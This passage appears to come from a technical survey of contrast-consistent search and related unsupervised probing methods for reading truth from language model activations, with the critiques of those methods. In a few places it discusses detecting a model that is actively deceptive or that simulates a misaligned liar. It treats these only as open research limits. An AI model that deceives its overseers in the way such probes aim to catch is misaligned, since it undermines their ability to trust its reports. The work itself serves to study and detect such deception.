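Here *x* and *x̃* are the two views of an item, and the first term penalises disagreement between them. H is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they are spread evenly. Contrastive learning approximates this loss when there are many mismatched items.

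The proof has three steps. First, some function of the content alone has evenly spread values. A network that outputs it has no disagreement and the highest possible entropy, so every network with the lowest loss must achieve both. Second, if a network's output depended on a style latent, the two views would sometimes disagree when that latent changed. The best networks therefore use only content. Third, their outputs fill every available dimension evenly, which would be impossible if they had merged different values of the content. It follows that

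*g*(*x*) = *h*(*c*)

where *c* is the content and *h* is an invertible function.

The theorem therefore recovers the content as a block. The output contains all the information about the unchanged latents and nothing else, but *h* may mix those latents in any invertible way, including the rotation in Locatello and colleagues' argument. If truth and a rival are both unchanged, each entry of the output may depend on both. A second view separates the latents that change from those that don't, but the original problem remains unsolved within the block.

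If truth is the only unchanged latent, *h* is an invertible function of one variable, so it must be either increasing or decreasing. Even this ideal case leaves the sign undetermined.

### How well the theorem describes real images

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested common ways of making views, using computer-generated images of seven kinds of object for which they knew every latent. They scored how well simple predictors recovered several latents from the network's output, with 1 as a perfect score.

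| How the views differ | Kind of object | Object's position | Background colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Distorting the colours removed background colour as a shared feature but left position, and cropping did the reverse. The network learned the kind of object well only when the two views differed in both ways. This fits the experiments on competing features but doesn't quite match the theorem, which predicts that the kind of object should always be part of the recovered block, since it is the same in both views in all three rows. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the latents directly and rendered a new image instead of editing the finished picture, the score for the kind of object was 1.00 every time.

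They offer several explanations. Editing a picture can change several latents in a fixed relation, as when rotating the picture also moves the object in it. Editing can also introduce variation that no latent describes, and the network may learn any of it that the views share. Training also uses limited data and may not reach the lowest possible loss.

The size of the output matters too. With too few entries, the network learned a mixture that left out some of the content, and with too many, it encoded style in the extra ones.

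Another problem is that the theorem requires continuous latents, whereas a statement is normally either true or false. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, found evidence that this requirement matters. They extended the theorem to views of different types, such as pictures and captions, each with its own latents. They then generated pictures with captions phrased in one of five ways. The phrasing affected only the captions, so the network should have discarded it. A classifier could still identify the phrasing from the network's output with 48% to 80% accuracy, which Daunhawer and colleagues attribute to phrasing being a discrete variable.

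### More than two views

In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) allow any number of views, each depending on only some of the latents. They prove that, for any set of two or more views, contrastive learning can recover the block of latents that all the views in the set share.

Further views can therefore isolate a feature that no pair of views isolates. Suppose there are three rivals, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the views depend on these latents:

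| View | Latents |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | truth, *a*, *b* |
| 2 | truth, *a*, *c* |
| 3 | truth, *b*, *c* |

Any two views share truth and one rival, so a pair can recover only a mixture. All three together share only truth.

However, adding views doesn't help separate truth from a rival feature that is present in every view. In an example from Yao and colleagues, four views depend on different subsets of six latents. Every view depends on the first two latents and lacks one of the other four. Every set of views therefore shares the first two, so comparing blocks of shared latents can never separate them. If those two latents were truth and common belief, adding a fifth view that depended on both would not separate them either.

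### A rule for designing views

These results imply that agreement between views isolates a feature only if the views differ in everything else. Daunhawer and colleagues point out that a style latent with no chance of changing between views would count as content. If the views share even one feature besides truth, then, agreement leaves truth mixed with that feature.

In theory, a rival feature can be ruled out if it changes even occasionally between the views, but this may not be enough in practice, because the theorem also assumes that truth never changes between them. If noise makes the truth feature differ between views on 5% of items, while the rival differs on only 1%, a method that selects the feature with the strongest agreement, such as CCA, will select the rival.

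Under this rule, the information that replaces labels comes from the choice of how to alter an image. Von Kügelgen and colleagues observe that this choice determines what counts as content and is arguably a weak form of supervision. People can recolour a photograph of a dog without knowing that it shows a dog, because they know that recolouring doesn't change what kind of object a photograph shows. Applying the rule to truth would require ways of altering a statement that preserve its truth but can change everything else about it. The wording is easy to vary, but other features are much harder, because a reworded statement usually has the same topic and people are about as likely to believe it.

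In contrast pairs, truth is one of the features that change between the two texts rather than one they share, so it can be confused with the other features that reverse with it.

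## Contrast-consistent search: truth as the feature that flips under negation (2022)

In contrast-consistent search (CCS), Burns and colleagues looked for a feature that reverses between the two texts of a contrast pair, as truth does. They expected few other features in a language model to behave this way, so the search would have a good chance of finding truth.

### From questions to probabilities

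The method turns a list of unanswered questions into contrast pairs and records the model's activations for the last token of each text. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. For datasets such as film reviews, a text counts as true if it gives the right label.

The next step subtracts each group's average. Suppose that along some direction a final "Yes" adds 5 and a final "No" subtracts 5, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. The "Yes" texts lie at 6 or 4, and the "No" texts at −4 or −6. Without the subtraction, a probe along this direction could give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. It would pass any test of consistency and confidence, but it would answer "Yes" to every question. If half the correct answers are "Yes", the group averages are 5 and −5, and subtracting them leaves +1 for every true text and −1 for every false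 one.

The result is less even if 80% of the correct answers are "Yes". The averages are then 5.6 and −5.6, which leaves true "Yes" texts at only 0.4 and false ones at −1.6. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the correct answers in each dataset. Balancing requires labels, so their experiments used slightly more supervision than the method itself needs.

A linear probe then gives each text *x* a probability p(x) of being true. Training chooses the probe's weights and constant term to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

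consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is zero. For a single pair, the losses work out as follows:

| p("Yes" text) | p("No" text) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
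| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either loss alone has a useless solution. A probe could minimize the consistency loss by always giving 0.5, or the confidence loss by always giving 0. With both losses, the lowest total loss for a probe that gives both texts the same probability is 0.2, which it gets by always giving 0.4, while a confident, consistent probe can get close to 0.

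To answer a question, CCS averages the estimates from the two texts:

p̃(q) = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

If the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.8 and the "No" text 0.3, the average of 0.8 and 1 − 0.3 is 0.75, so the answer is "Yes", provided someone has established that high scores mean true rather than false.

In multi-view terms, p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) are two predictions of the same answer, one from each view, and the consistency loss penalises their disagreement. Earlier multi-view methods also penalised disagreement, but they used labels to choose among the predictors that agreed. In place of labels, CCS has only the confidence loss, which excludes constant predictors and little else. Swapping the two probabilities in any pair leaves the total loss unchanged, so a list of confident random answers scores as well as a list of correct ones. The probe can produce only answers that can be computed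 from a weighted sum of activations, and the hope is that few lists other than the correct one can be produced this way. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the loss.

### Accuracy on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models. RoBERTa and DeBERTa were trained to fill in missing words, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, to predict the next word. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each use an encoder network to read a text and a decoder network to write the answer. The ten datasets covered review sentiment, article topics, story completion, question answering, common sense and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers used 1,000 examples from each dataset, except for one with 500, and phrased the questions in about nine ways per dataset.

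*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* trains the CCS probe ten times on each dataset from random starting points and keeps the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels. It compares CCS with zero-shot prompting, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so a calibrated version of zero-shot prompting shifts the threshold until each answer comes up half the time. The paper also trains a supervised probe as a ceiling for accuracy.

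| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The table omits T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets. Its calibrated zero-shot accuracy was 90.5%, against 77.6% for CCS.

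CCS beat calibrated prompting by four points on average, which closes about a quarter of the gap to the supervised probe. Most of the gain came from T5. Without it, the average advantage is under two points, and some of that may come from choosing the probe's sign on the test set. CCS was also less sensitive to phrasing, with a standard deviation in accuracy across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting. Newer models have long since surpassed all six models tested in 2022, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The work was influential because a search without labels did this well.

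A simpler method did nearly as well. Burns and colleagues subtracted the activations of each "No" text from those of its "Yes" text, found the direction along which these differences varied most, and classified each question by whether its difference was positive or negative along that direction. This scored 70.1% on average without using a consistency or confidence loss, which suggests that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs. Later ablations of the loss examined this more closely.

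CCS also worked with surprisingly little data. Accuracy improved with more pairs, but a few were often enough. Sometimes even one was, though results with a single pair varied widely between datasets. When there are far fewer pairs than activations, some linear probe can usually fit any list of answers, correct or not, so a low loss can't explain the method's success with so few pairs. Burns and colleagues conclude that truth is salient in these models. This is plausible for their datasets, but it means the method depends on that salience.

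### Is it more than the model's own answer?

A probe that only recovered the model's upcoming output would be of little use. Burns and colleagues tried to separate what the model outputs from what it represents as true by putting absurd answers before each question, such as that telescopes work by emitting beams from the eye and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context might then keep giving wrong answers while still representing the right ones.

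With UnifiedQA, this prefix cut calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the zero-shot accuracy of the other five models changed by about three points at most, and sometimes rose. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect as the absurd one. UnifiedQA's accuracy may therefore have dropped because the prefix was unusual, rather than because it encouraged false answers.

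The result also depended on the choice of activations. The figures above come from UnifiedQA's encoder. With activations from its decoder, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for prompting. So CCS can inherit errors from the model's output if it uses activations too close to it.

Burns and colleagues got better evidence from another experiment, which used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They put the proposed label in the middle of the prompt, before the text of an Amazon review, so there was no obvious reason for the model's output at the final token to reveal whether the label was right. A method that read the answer from that output scored 71.6%, while CCS scored 93.7% using the activations for the same token. This shows that CCS can find information that is largely missing from the output. But that information concerned the sentiment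 of reviews, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had a general representation of truth.

Burns and colleagues trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This rules out many features peculiar to one dataset, such as a preference for one label, but not a feature other than truth that is present in every dataset, such as whether a typical person would accept the text.

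### The case for a short list of suspects

Collin Burns, the paper's first author, discusses that rival in a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge…” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), and explains why the search might work even for models that know more than people do.

The argument is that tracking whether the text so far is true helps a model predict what comes next, because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. Neural networks often represent useful features in simple ways, sometimes as a single direction in their activations. Truth also satisfies logical rules that most other features don't.

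To extend this beyond human knowledge, Burns imagines giving a future model a series of very hard questions with correct answers that no person could have supplied, followed by a new question. A good predictor should continue with another correct answer if it can work one out. This would require it to represent that the earlier answers were correct. Burns offers this as a prediction and adds that developers might have to adjust the model's prompt or training for it to hold.

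Such a model would presumably also represent what a human would say, which is just as consistent under negation. Burns's answer to this problem rests on four hypotheses:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. It might track whether a statement is true and whether people would believe it, but it has no reason to track what Bill Gates would think of every statement unless the prompt asks.
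2. A method like CCS can find all of these features, perhaps by finding one and then searching for others that are uncorrelated with it.
3. One of them is the model's own judgement.
4. Further properties that need no labels can supply the few bits required to pick it out.

Each bit is one yes-or-no choice, so three bits are enough to choose among eight features. Burns expected to need between one and three bits, and thought that even ten, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not make much difference. By this reasoning, agreement between views only has to narrow the candidates to a short list that includes truth.

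If the list contains only the model's judgement and what a human would say, a suggestion from Beth Barnes could separate them. On questions that only the model can answer, the human feature should be near 50%, while the model's judgement should be confident. The loss is already lower for confident answers, since it is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 but 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A search restricted to such questions would therefore tend to avoid the human feature.

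This works only if that feature is undecided. People are often confident and wrong, especially when they think they have all the relevant facts, and a feature that predicts their opinions would then give confident predictions too. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which they know people have no opinion. That seems workable for separating two known candidates, but it assumes that the model evaluates such questions when it reads them. Burns lists it as a serious worry that this assumption could fail, because a model could have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to sentences, much as a game-playing program has knowledge of the game that it never puts into words.

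A third candidate might be what a misaligned AI would say. Burns suggests that simulating a liar involves keeping track of the lies, so the features behind the dishonest answers should be better than those behind the honest answers at predicting where the two sets differ. Burns calls this only a rough sketch.

The post is also frank about what the experiments leave open. According to Burns, they do not show that:

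- future models will represent truth simply on questions that people can't answer;
- existing models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense;
- the method can tell a model's beliefs from what a human would say;
- it can recover superhuman knowledge;
- it can detect lies by a model that is actively deceptive;
- it is ready for practical use.

The method still sometimes scored no better than chance, and it seemed less reliable on models that predict the next word, for reasons Burns did not understand. Burns also guessed that current models may represent only what a human would say is true. If so, every result in the 2022 paper could come from that feature, and no test on questions with known, uncontroversial answers would reveal this.

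### Searching for concepts by their shape

Negation is only one of the rules that truth obeys, and other concepts have their own rules. *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (Hänni et al., 2023) proposes a general method of writing down the relations a concept should satisfy, then searching a model for features that satisfy them.

The programme borrows from Ramsification, a way of giving meaning to the new terms in a theory. Suppose a theory says that electrons have charge, that charged things tickle, and that electrons cause lightning. "Electron" and "charge" then mean whatever makes these sentences true as often as possible. Hänni notes that contrived meanings can also make the sentences true. The proposed remedy is to consider only features that a trained model has learned, because these are more likely to be natural concepts.

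Nobody had a complete list of a model's features, so CCS searches through directions instead. The model may never use many of these directions, which weakens the remedy considerably.

To identify truth, the programme would add further rules of logic. If a feature marks "A" and "if A then B" as true, it should also mark "B" as true, and a loss can penalise it when it doesn't. This would exclude features that merely reverse under negation, but not features that track the opinions of a speaker who reasons consistently.

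In Hänni's other examples, too, unintended quantities satisfy the proposed constraints. In a model that predicts how a physical system develops, one could look for quantities that stay constant over time but differ between systems. Energy and momentum qualify, but so does any weighted sum of them. One could also look for a model's preferences by requiring that the value of a mixed lottery be the probability-weighted average of its prizes' values. The expected physical weight of the prize also satisfies this rule. Hänni acknowledges the problem and suggests prompts or training that make preferences more prominent, so the method again relies on salience to identify the intended feature because the relations alone can't. The team had not yet run any of the new experiments it proposed.

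### How many truth-like features, and how simple?

Early doubts about CCS centred on the first of Burns's hypotheses. Language models are good at playing roles, and any role that accepts a statement rejects its negation. A model might therefore represent what a Marxist, a libertarian and a devout believer would each say, along with superhuman versions of each, and the list of candidate features could run to hundreds. That number alone would not defeat the proposal, since ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,024 candidates. But the candidates would agree on most questions and differ in overlapping ways, and a probe that is wrong 29% of the time would make them hard to tell apart.

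The count can be far higher if any direction qualifies. Suppose a model stores each fact in its own activation, +1 when a text asserts the fact and −1 when a text denies it. Any direction that weights each activation by +1 or −1 then reverses perfectly under negation. Four facts allow 16 such directions, and 100 facts allow 2¹⁰⁰. Picking the right one for 100 facts would take 100 bits, the same as labelling every fact.

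Real models are unlikely to store facts this way, but they may well store related facts in groups, such as the claims that divide two political parties. Even ten independent groups would give 1,024 combinations. A model of limited size can't compute an exponential number of different features, but CCS accepts any direction with a low loss, whether or not the model computes or uses the corresponding feature.

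A reply under Burns's post questioned whether the absence of labels mattered much compared with how simply the model represents truth. On this view, if a model represents truth linearly, honest answers are simpler to read from its activations than answers calculated to look true, so a supervised probe that favours simple solutions should find truth too. If the model represents truth in a complicated way, an unsupervised search has no obvious advantage. Labels could also be useful alongside consistency, with one used to train the probe and the other to check it.

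The same reply gave a more cautious interpretation of the accuracy figures than the paper had. Matching zero-shot prompting is unsurprising, because a model that is about to give an answer probably has a clear feature for that answer, so only the improvement over prompting is informative. The gap between the method and the supervised probe is also hard to interpret, because a probe may learn from labels what the task requires as well as which answers the model represents as true.

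Burns had been surprised that unlabelled activations could compete with prompting, and saw simplicity as only part of what was needed. The aim was to combine enough properties of truth that nothing else satisfied them all, and human oversight seemed unlikely to help much with that. Burns's view and the reply differed less on the prediction that future models will represent truth simply, even where people don't know it. Burns gave this a probability of 75–80%, mostly by including cases where developers would have to adjust the model first. In the reply, the estimate was better than even for some time after models pass human level.

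## The discovery that other features pass the same test (2023)

Burns expected truth to be one of only a few features in a language model that reverse when a statement is negated. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proved that the CCS loss alone excludes almost nothing. For any list of yes-or-no answers to the training questions, some probe gives exactly those answers and has the lowest possible loss.

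### Any answers can have the lowest loss

The first theorem starts with an arbitrary rule *h* that gives each question *q* a 1 or a 0. For example, *h* might be 1 if the question has an even number of letters. It then answers "yes" to "Are cats mammals?", which has 14, and "no" to "Is snow white?", which has 11. Now take a probe with these outputs:

p(x⁺) = *h*(*q*) and p(x⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*)

On every pair, its losses are

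consistency loss = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0

confidence loss = min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe does better. The averaged answer is ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*, which means that this probe answers questions by counting their letters. (The function σ never quite reaches 0 or 1, but a real probe can come as close as we like.)

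The second theorem covers imperfect probes. The proof starts with any trained probe and any other list of answers. It keeps the probe's two probabilities wherever the probe already gives the listed answer, and replaces each with one minus its value wherever it doesn't. If the probe gave 0.8 to the "Yes" text and 0.3 to the "No" text, the new values are 0.2 and 0.7. The averaged answer changes from 0.75 to 0.25, but the consistency loss stays at 0.01.

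The original confidence loss would change slightly, from 0.09 to 0.04, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by using

min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻))²

which is 0.04 in both cases. So whatever loss a probe reaches, another probe reaches the same loss with any answers we choose, and a low loss is not in itself a reason to trust the answers.

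Both theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. If a model's activations don't encode the number of letters, no linear probe can apply that rule to new questions. The restriction to linear probes rules out much less on the training questions, because there are usually far fewer pairs than activations. The probe the method learns therefore depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no principled argument that these favour truth, so the case for CCS has to rest on experiments.

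### What the two halves share

The cause is the overlap between the views. Both halves of a contrast pair contain the whole question, so every feature of the question is perfectly redundant. A probe can therefore compute *h* from either half and output *h* or 1 − *h* depending on the last word.

Conditional independence fails completely, because the "Yes" text determines the "No" text even when the correct answer is known. In Blum and Mitchell's graph, independence joined all the pages of a class into one group, which left only four compatible labellings. Here each "Yes" text occurs with a single "No" text, so *N* questions form *N* separate groups and allow 2*ᴺ* labellings, a 121-digit number for 400 questions. The first theorem shows the same problem in CCS, where the two views "agree" if their readings are opposite.

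### How an unchanging word can pass

The theorems don't explain one of the experimental results, that CCS often sorted film reviews by a word added to them. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each review, using the same word in both halves of a pair. A probe that gave 1 to every "Banana" text and 0 to every "Shed" text would therefore have a consistency loss of 1 on every pair, so training should avoid it.

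Sam Marks, first author of *The Geometry of Truth*, raised this objection in an online discussion of the paper. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probe had learned the exclusive-or (XOR) of the added word and the label. The XOR of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one is true. If we code each feature as +1 or −1, their product carries the same information, because it is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ.

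| Text ends with | Added word (*b*) | Label (*ℓ*) | Product (*bℓ*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "positive. Banana" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "negative. Banana" | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| "positive. Shed" | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| "negative. Shed" | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The top two rows form one pair, and the bottom two form another. The added word stays the same within each pair, but the product flips. A probe that reads the product classifies every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative, with a loss near zero.

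Subtracting the group averages removes the label but not its product with the final word. The label is +1 in every "positive" text, so its average there is +1, and subtraction reduces it to 0. But half of the "positive" texts end with "Banana" and half with "Shed", so the product already averages 0 and subtraction leaves it unchanged.

Truth, which the method is supposed to find, has the same form as its rival. Each is a feature that both halves share, multiplied by the label *ℓ*. Let *s* be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The label is correct when it matches *s*, so truth is the product *sℓ*. A stronger normalisation that removed every such product would remove truth as well.

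A linear probe can't construct the product from the word and the label. Suppose its score were α*b* + β*ℓ* + *c*. The scores in the first and last rows add up to 2*c* and would both have to be positive, so *c* would have to be positive. But the scores in the middle two rows also add up to 2*c*, and they would both have to be negative, which is a contradiction. So the probe can read the product only if the model represents it along a separate direction.

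### Do models represent such products?

Shah claimed that language models represent XORs of arbitrary features. Marks found this hard to believe because a model would have no obvious use for most such combinations, and ran experiments to disprove it. Marks (2024) reports in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* that the results supported Shah's claim.

Marks took statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. A linear probe on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B could read the XOR of "contains Alice" and "contains not" with near-perfect accuracy on new statements, even though this XOR has no particular meaning. Marks then averaged the activations of the plain and the negated statements separately and subtracted each group's average from its members, much as CCS does with its two groups. After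 that, no linear probe could detect "not", but the XOR was still readable. This confirms the two steps that Shah's explanation depends on, though in a different model and on different texts.

The combination seems to come from training. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but they were no more than 75% accurate on the XOR of the two. A linear probe can reach that accuracy by getting three of the four cases right.

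Someone who tried to reproduce the result with another model and Amazon reviews also reached only 75% accuracy on the XOR, compared with more than 90% on each feature alone. So the strongest version of the claim, that models represent the XOR of any two features they represent, may be false. Nobody has settled why models represent so many XORs. Shah suggested that XORs are especially useful after "Yes" or "No", since the answer is right only if it matches the truth of what came before. Another commenter on the post suggested that a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, which would be enough for a probe to detect the XOR.

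These products seem to be less salient than the features they combine. A labelled probe for truth trained only on statements that begin with "Alice:" cannot distinguish truth from the XOR of truth with the speaker. If the two were equally salient, the probe would rely on both and fall to 50% accuracy on statements that begin with "Bob:". Marks found that probes transferred well between the speakers.

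CCS removes this protection. Subtracting the averages removes the label, which would otherwise be a very salient feature, and the consistency loss rules out the added word. Most of the remaining candidates are products, including truth, so truth has no advantage in simplicity over the others.

### Banana, Alice and the professor

Farquhar and colleagues tested T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions) and Chinchilla-70B. For each setting they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and reported the results of all 50. Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss, which would hide any disagreement between runs. Farquhar and colleagues also tried two methods that don't use a consistency loss. One, the simpler method from the 2022 paper, applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences between the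 two halves' activations. The other, k-means, sorts the same differences into two clusters.

With Chinchilla, PCA and k-means both grouped the film reviews by the added word, "Banana" or "Shed". The CCS probes gave mixed results, and a substantial number of them matched the added word perfectly. When the task was to identify the topic of an encyclopedia text, the correct topic was more salient than the added word, so PCA and k-means found the topic, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. The added words also had less effect with T5-FLAN-XXL.

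In the next experiment, the text added to each prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. This effect appeared after a single mention of her opinion in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but took about five emphatic mentions in T5-FLAN-XXL.

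Farquhar and colleagues note that their results fit two explanations equally well. The probes may have found what the model takes Alice to believe, or they may detect only whether the word in Alice's opinion is the same as the label. The second explanation is simpler and doesn't require the model to represent a believer. It uses the same product as the "Banana" case, with Alice's word in place of "Banana".

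The third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the text being classified. The model sees three worked examples in which Alice chooses the topic of a text. She is anti-capitalist, so she deliberately gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. The researchers drew half of the test texts from companies and half from thirteen other topics, and used only the other topics to choose each probe's sign. With Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means were less affected and usually gave the correct topic, although a plot of the activations also showed groups that matched Alice's answers.

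Word matching can't explain that result, so it is better evidence that a probe can track a simulated person's answers. There is still some doubt about whether the probe is making an error. The last line of each text states that Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2", and the prompt has just explained that she won't choose "Company", so a probe that predicts her answer is arguably right about whether that line is true.

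The results for the other two models were less clear. T5-FLAN-XXL gave mostly correct answers with either prompt. The T5-11B probes mostly learned to separate companies from everything else, even when the prompt didn't mention Alice's politics. That division was already prominent in the data, and nobody had added it deliberately.

The last experiment compared three prompts for Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, without adding a rival feature. The first prompt only asked whether a proposed answer was true or false. The second began with an instruction to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and the third presented the same instruction as one given to a Professor Smith. Accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic in the T5 models, and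 T5-11B mostly stayed near chance.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods are sensitive to irrelevant details, since a method that detected knowledge shouldn't depend on instructing the model to take questions literally. But the instruction may have affected the model rather than the search, by leading the model to evaluate answers it otherwise wouldn't evaluate properly. A supervised probe tested on new questions could distinguish these explanations. They measured supervised accuracy on the probe's training questions, so their result can't show whether the plain prompt's activations contained the answers in a form that carries over to new questions.

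Most of these prompts were artificial, and Canavan and colleagues tested more realistic data in 2026.

### A natural rival: the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already seen CCS fail without any planted feature. They used plain statements about science and companies, paired with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". This is closer to the original idea of negation than labelled film reviews are. They trained CCS probes on LLaMA-30B, a model with 60 layers, and got these results:

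| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

All the probes had very low losses but close to chance accuracy. In layers 56 and 60, they classified nearly every plain statement as true and nearly every negated one as false. About half the statements of each kind were true, so this did not help answer the questions. The probe in layer 52 reached a low loss in some other way.

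Subtracting the averages should have prevented the probes from detecting "not", but Huben (2022) had described in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* how such a signal could survive. If an activation is +1 in texts of one kind and −1 in texts of the other, but has the wrong sign 10% of the time, the averages are 0.8 and −0.8. After subtraction, the typical values are +0.2 and −0.2, and the exceptions are −1.8 and +1.8. Every value keeps its original sign, and a probe with large weights can turn even 0.2 into a confident answer. Huben raised this with Burns, who replied that in practice CCS seemed to find truth rather than stranger features of this kind.

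The choice of probe may have made the problem worse. The results in the table come from a neural network with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can use differences between the groups that no linear probe could. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried other methods and settings, but accuracy never rose above 57%. They accept that a better normalisation might hide the word "not", but don't think this would solve the main problem.

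Labels didn't fully solve the problem either. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, a probe could fit labels for truth and still learn something else. They trained supervised probes on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on a seventh, scientific facts. The probes classified 81–83% of the plain facts correctly but only 37–41% of the negated ones. Adding the plain facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to 53–60%.

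### Why coherence isn't enough

Levinstein and Herrmann's broader argument is that no requirement of logical coherence can isolate truth. For any statement *x* and any property *P* that a statement might have, such as being commonly believed, the laws of probability give

Pr(*x* and *P*(*x*)) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*(*x*)) = 1

A probe is therefore perfectly consistent if it assigns "true and commonly believed" to one half of a pair and the exact opposite to the other.

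The feature "true and commonly believed" is a less natural example than it looks. If a statement is true but hardly anyone believes it, the statement lacks this feature, and so does its negation, which is false. A probe that applied the same test to both would give each a 0 and have a consistency loss of 1. To pass, the probe must detect whether a statement is negated and apply a different test if it is. Common belief alone is a more serious rival to truth. People who accept a statement usually reject its negation, so a probe for common belief can apply the same test to both.

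Checking all the laws of probability would exclude some rival features, but it would not exclude the opinions of someone who reasons consistently. Hänni's additional rules of logic would not exclude them either.

Levinstein and Herrmann add that even a successful CCS probe wouldn't give the model's own probabilities. If a model considers a statement 60% likely, the accurate outputs are 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation, with a confidence loss of 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 reduce the loss to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty. At best, CCS could show which statements the model accepts.

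### How many truth-like features are there?

Burns's only possible defence against the theorems and the distractor experiments is the hypothesis that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree, as Huben had in 2022. They argue that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and many famous individuals.

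Neither side has counted the features that pass the test. Burns offered the claim as a hypothesis, and the 2022 experiments didn't test it. The experiments with Alice don't refute it, because their prompts described Alice's opinions or habits, and Burns had made an exception for people mentioned in the prompt.

The DeepMind team also tried a more direct test. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with certain mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS would discover those beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. The idea could have been wrong, Chinchilla could have been too weak to detect the pattern, or the code could have had a bug. The team was sure of one problem, that the probes often didn't generalize from the training statements to the statements used to interpret them. Most of the team still gave their original hypothesis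 a probability of 90–95%, though they were less confident than before.

The work on XORs is better evidence against a short list, because any feature of the question can pass the test if the model combines it with the answer word, even if the feature doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. In the discussion of the XOR results, Marks thought that researchers might be able to handle a list of rivals like "true according to Alice", but not one that included arbitrary combinations of features. Burns's hypothesis could still hold in a weaker form, in which many features pass the test but only a few are salient. The "Banana" experiment shows that which features are salient depends on the data as well as the model.

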